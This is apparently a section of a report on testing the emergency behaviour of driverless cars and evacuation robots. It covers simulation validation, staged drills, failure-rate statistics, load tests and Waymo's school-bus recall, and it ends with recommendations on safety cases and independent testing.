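A car that can still drive should not treat stopping as safe when smoke, floodwater or an attacker threatens it. The passenger should have a button that cancels the destination and sends the car to the nearest safe place, unless responders order otherwise. If the car can't move, the company should contact the emergency services and tell the passenger whether to stay inside or get out. These passenger requirements are judgements based on a few reported incidents, but a frightened passenger shouldn't have to wait in an ordinary customer-support queue.

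## How can emergency behaviour be tested before and after deployment?

Tests before release can show that a machine behaves correctly in the emergencies its testers thought of. They can rarely show that it fails less than once in 1,000 encounters, and nobody can stage a set of citywide disasters to test it in. Developers and officials therefore also have to measure what happens on the road, including after a repair. Waymo's cars, for example, kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix that the company had validated.

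### Checking evacuation software

Fire engineers use simulation to estimate how long a building takes to empty. *The Process of Verification and Validation of Building Fire Evacuation Models* (Ronchi, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two checks on such software. Verification checks that a program calculates what its developers intended, and it needs only invented cases with known answers. For instance, a simulated person who walks alone across the office floor from the opening example should take 30 seconds. Validation checks how well the results match reality for the intended use. It requires measurements of real people, which are scarce, and validating a model for one kind of evacuation doesn't validate it for another.

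Developers of evacuation models long borrowed their tests from guidelines for passenger ships, which didn't explain how to compare results with experimental data. ISO published ISO 20414, a standard for buildings, in November 2020 and confirmed it in June 2026. The ISO draft lists 21 verification tests and nine validation tests. The verification tests include opposing streams of people, an exit whose availability changes, and people's preference for familiar exits. The validation tests include the delay before people move and bottlenecks at openings.

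None of the 30 test titles mentions a robot. The two closest tests cover opposing streams, which resemble a robot driving against the crowd, and social influence on exit choice, which resembles the effect of a guide robot. A simulation program could pass both tests and still model robots incorrectly. To validate it, researchers would have to film people passing a real robot and compare their movements with those in the simulation.

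Testers would need to check a simulation's individual paths as well as its totals, which Lovreglio (2026) calls microscopic and macroscopic validation. If a simulation lets people squeeze past a robot too closely but also makes them walk too slowly, the two errors could cancel out and produce the right total time.

Many programs also draw each person's delay and walking speed at random, so every run gives a different answer. Ronchi and colleagues propose criteria for deciding when enough runs have been done. Suppose evacuation times vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, and an engineer does 100 runs with a guide robot and 100 without. The 95% margin on the difference is:

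1.96 × 20 × √(2 ÷ 100) = 5.5 seconds

A five-second saving could therefore be due to chance. More runs would narrow the margin of error, but they wouldn't correct a wrong assumption about how many people follow the robot.

### Emergency scenes for driving simulators

A developer can create an emergency scene by adding an ambulance to a recording of an ordinary drive. But the other cars repeat their recorded movements, so if the driverless car pulls over where it originally drove on, the car behind may pass through it. Using simulated drivers that react avoids this, but the result then depends on how realistic those drivers are.

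Another method is to build a simulated scene and vary its features. If six features, such as the ambulance's direction and the type of junction, each have four settings, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 versions. A computer can run them all, or search for more versions similar to those where the car only just made way.

This method is useful for finding failures but not for estimating how often they happen. A car that fails in 41 of the 4,096 versions (1%) could fail far more often in traffic if those 41 are the common ones. Simulated sensors add another error, as was seen when the siren detectors trained on simulated sound were tested on real recordings.

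### Virtual reality and felt danger

Virtual reality puts a real person into the simulation. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* describes a Penn State platform in which a physical robot first asks the participant questions in the laboratory. The participant then puts on a headset, sees a virtual copy of the room and the robot, and walks through the virtual buildings using special footwear. The emergency is either a gunman or a fire. In the fire, bystanders collapse as smoke fills the building.

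The equipment can track where people walk and look, how wide their pupils are and how hard they grip, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of anxiety. Eye tracking could help show whether people who follow a robot have seen the other exit, which the 2016 mock fire did not settle.

Virtual-reality tests are limited because participants know the smoke can't hurt them and they can take off the headset. A racing pulse doesn't prove that they feel in danger, because a sudden gunshot will startle even someone who feels safe.

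The researchers planned to check the platform by comparing virtual experiments with physical ones. The group later reported similar behaviour in both, but this is only a weak check because the physical experiments used different emergencies and buildings. A stricter check would use the same robot and the same fire in both settings. A team would need about 140 participants in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% of people following the robot in one and 85% in the other.

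### Staged emergencies

A staged fire in a real building can be more convincing, but only if participants don't know that it is staged. According to the Penn State paper, participants who believe the fire is real may panic and get hurt, while data from those who don't are of uncertain value. Participants also know they have joined an experiment, so they are suspicious from the start.

US rules on human research let an ethics review board waive or alter informed consent only if the study carries minimal risk, roughly the risk of everyday life, and meets several other conditions. Deceiving people about the purpose of a questionnaire easily qualifies as minimal risk, but convincing them that the building is on fire may not, since they could fall on the stairs or relive a fire they once survived. Making the fire more believable also makes it harder to describe the risk as minimal.

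Researchers can screen out volunteers with asthma, heart disease or a history of trauma. This protects them, but it also excludes from the test people who might need the most help in a real evacuation.

A reasonable compromise is to tell volunteers weeks ahead that one of several sessions may include a staged emergency, without revealing which. A member of staff should be close enough to stop the trial, which can end once the participant has chosen a route. Staff should then debrief the participant immediately, explain what was fake and why, and let them withdraw their data. A call a few days later would pick up distress that wasn't apparent on the day. The team also has to ask participants not to tell others about the staged emergency, because a few students who talk could spoil the experiment for everyone else on campus.

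### Closed courses and drills

On a closed course, testers can use a real car and a real siren without putting the public at risk. One such test took place in Austin in early December 2025, after Waymo had updated its software to stop its cars passing school buses. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the school district lent the company a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo brought two cars for the four-hour test. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said his staff did everything Waymo asked, but that the cars had two or three more violations afterwards.

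That shows how little a few hours in a parking lot can prove about how a vehicle will behave on a busy street, where other drivers may be ignoring the bus. The test may still have been useful, because its purpose may have been to collect data for the next update.

Drills with emergency crews have the same weakness if the crews behave too neatly. Waymo's cars recognised officers' instructions in TÜV SÜD's tests, but several did not respond to hand signals after the Austin shooting. A more demanding drill would let firefighters lay hoses, block lanes and step out of view as they do at work. It would also connect the cars to the fleet's regular remote assistance centre on an ordinary shift, rather than to engineers expecting the call. The crews should score the drill, since they know whether they could have got a stretcher past the cars.

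### How many clean encounters are enough?

Even a perfect record leaves room for failures that haven't happened yet. If a car fails in a proportion *p* of encounters, the chance of *n* independent encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a robot or vehicle handles n emergency encounters without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 100 such encounters, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure, and more if any failures occur.

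| Failures seen | Upper bound on the failure rate | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ *n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ *n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ *n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ *n* | 10,500 |

The California DMV requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, and another 50,000 without one, before a company can apply to deploy ordinary cars commercially. Suppose a car meets an emergency vehicle on a call once every 500 miles, an invented figure. Each phase would then include about 100 encounters, enough to rule out a failure rate above 3% but not one of 2%. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put Waymo's driving at two million miles a week, which would produce 4,000 encounters a week at the same rate. Most evidence of a low failure rate will therefore come after deployment, provided that someone records the encounters.

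The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent and that the software stays the same. Five robotaxis queued behind the same fire engine provide much less information than five cars on different days, and repeating one closed-course scene 3,000 times mainly shows that the car can handle that scene. A new software release can introduce a fault that no earlier encounter could have revealed, so a careful company would treat the old record as weaker evidence and rerun its tests.

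### Load tests for a citywide failure

A blackout that stops 1,000 cars counts as one event, because all the cars stop for the same reason. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would have to get through about 30 citywide disasters without a failure to show that it copes with at least nine out of ten, and no city will wait for that many.

In a load test, the company sends its remote assistance workers as many simulated requests as the whole fleet could produce, while test callers ring the line for emergency responders. If all 1,000 cars in the earlier queue example requested help at once, the 70 workers, taking 30 seconds per request, would need about seven minutes to answer them all.

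Testers should keep raising the load until the system breaks down, because a city learns more from the breaking point than from a pass at a level the company chose. The blackout of December 2025 was in effect an unplanned load test for Waymo, and recordings of the requests made during it would be good material for the next test.

Tests should measure accuracy as well as speed, because tired workers with a long queue may make mistakes. Some of the test requests should therefore have known answers. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 correct answers in a row would put the error rate below about one in 1,000 for questions of that kind.

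Communications need a separate test. Engineers can cut the connection to several cars on a closed course and see whether each gets out of the lane without remote advice. It is hardest to reproduce the way a real disaster would strain dispatchers, phone networks and rival fleets all at once, so a city should sometimes run a joint exercise with all its operators. Even then, the result depends on the planners' guess about how bad the disaster will be.

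### What to measure on the road

Once a fleet is in service, four measurements would show fairly directly whether it gets in responders' way.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay per encounter | The emergency vehicle slows for the car | It is moving freely again | An average can hide one very long delay |
| Time to clear a lane | The car first blocks the way | A fire engine could get past | Starting at the phone call leaves out the wait before it |
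| Time to answer a call | The responder dials | Someone who can move the car answers | Leaving out abandoned calls improves the figure |
| Geofence compliance | An official sends the order | The last car leaves the area | Prompt instructions don't guarantee prompt departures |

Along with the average delay, a company should publish the longest delay and the share of encounters with delays above some limit, such as 30 seconds. If 99 encounters cause no delay and one holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes, the average delay is 24 seconds, which describes none of the 100 encounters.

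Many ambulances and fire engines already record their positions, as driverless cars do. Matching the two sets of records would identify encounters between them without firefighters having to report them. It would also show how fast the ambulance approached and whether it had to slow down. Cameras on the ambulance could record how long human drivers took to make way on the same trip. The reports that California now requires would supply only part of this information.

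### The school-bus recall

Waymo's school-bus problem came from features meant to keep its cars out of other vehicles' way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, explains that a car stopping for a bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and then drive on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The features already existed, but the fault appeared with a software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour.

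A change that makes a driverless car clear the road for an ambulance more readily could also make it move when it should stay stopped for a school bus or a police officer. The developer therefore has to test both behaviours after every change.

According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the school district's police found the violations by reviewing video from cameras on the buses, after news of a similar case in Georgia. The district's bus drivers had not reported any of them. Waymo's monitoring also recorded an event on September 22. The company began installing a fix on November 5 and finished on November 17.

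The Austin school district (Austin ISD) did not think the fix had worked. In a letter to Waymo, it counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo told it on November 5 that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel, but Waymo disagreed. On November 24, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo had stopped driving during those hours and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on December 10.

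By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, with five new violations in eight weeks. The drop from the earlier rate of 1.5 a week may be due to chance. If holidays took up three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced only seven or eight violations, and five or fewer would occur about one time in four even if the fix had done nothing.

Deciding whether a fix has worked takes patience. At 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without any would be fairly good evidence that the rate had dropped, since the chance of that at the old rate is 5%. Showing that it had dropped by 90%, to 0.15 a week, would take 20 clean school weeks:

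3 ÷ 0.15 = 20

A violation on January 12, 2026 had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo correctly stopped for a bus in Austin, then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A test of the driving software alone would have missed this error.

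Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. The district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, so human drivers commit far more violations in total. The cameras apply the same test to every driver, but no city has an equivalent test for how drivers respond to ambulances. A fair comparison would also need to account for how often each kind of driver encountered a stopped bus.

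Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that people who get a ticket tend not to reoffend, but "the Waymos were not learning". The company had paid every ticket on time, but a fleet's behaviour changes only when the company changes the software, and the change then applies to every car.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to determine whether an earlier recall had fixed Waymo vehicles' school bus safety violations. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and the causes of later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete. The agency's filing lists eight citations from Austin but keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo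 School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

A software fix can reduce the rate of incidents even if most of them happen after it. Suppose NHTSA had counted 40 incidents in the nine weeks between the faulty software's wide release and the end of the repair, and 60 in the following 50 weeks. Most would have come after the fix, although the weekly rate would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.2. The fix would have helped a good deal but still been inadequate. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened without the dates of the incidents, their total number and the number of buses the cars met.

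### What a safety case should contain

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The California DMV's 2026 rules require one that covers a company's hardware, software and operations. A safety case is useful because it links each claim to its evidence, and a reviewer can challenge that link. For example, a company might use tests with 5,000 simulated buses to support the claim that its car stays stopped for a school bus, but the January violation shows that this also depends on remote workers giving the right answer.

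For emergencies, a safety case should also state in advance what would make the company reconsider. The examples below use the requirements from the previous section, but their thresholds are invented.

| Claim | Main evidence | What should reopen the case |
|---|---|---|
| Cars make way in time | Simulated scenes, drills and delays on the road | Any delay over 30 seconds |
| Cars stay stopped when they must | Tests with buses and officers, including remote workers | A second violation on updated software |
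| Remote staff can handle a blackout | A load test at the full size of the fleet | A larger fleet or fewer staff |
| Cars clear the lane without a connection | Closed-course tests with the network cut | Any car that stays in the lane |

Reopening the case should lead to a practical step, such as restricting where the cars drive. NHTSA recorded that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the construction-zone fault. Waymo could similarly have kept cars away from school bus routes at certain hours, which would have been much cheaper than stopping the service.

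A building with guide robots needs a smaller safety case. Its central claim should be that people get out at least as safely with the robots as without them. Testing that claim requires running some drills with the robots switched off.

### Who should test, and who should see the results?

Ronchi and colleagues ask whether developers, users or a third party should test evacuation software, but don't answer. Developers know where their system is weak and can run millions of simulated scenes, but they also have a financial incentive to be lenient. An outside laboratory has less reason to be lenient, unless it depends on the developer for future contracts.

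A sensible arrangement would have the developer run routine simulations and an independent tester run scenes that the developer hasn't seen. If all the scenes were public, a company could tune its software to pass them. Fire and ambulance services should design the drills, and the companies should pay for the crews' time, because a crew taking part in a drill on a closed course can't answer emergency calls.

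In Austin, the school district could challenge Waymo because it had its own video. Company officials at first rejected the district's view that the cars threatened students, according to The Texas Tribune. A city that relies on a company's logs cannot check the company's account this way, so ambulance services should keep their own position records and video.

Companies have some reason to keep raw data private, since video shows bystanders and patients, and detailed logs could help a competitor. Regulators should see the full records, but the public needs only the number of encounters and failures, the delays and the software version. Publishing this information would not identify patients and would reveal little about how the software works.
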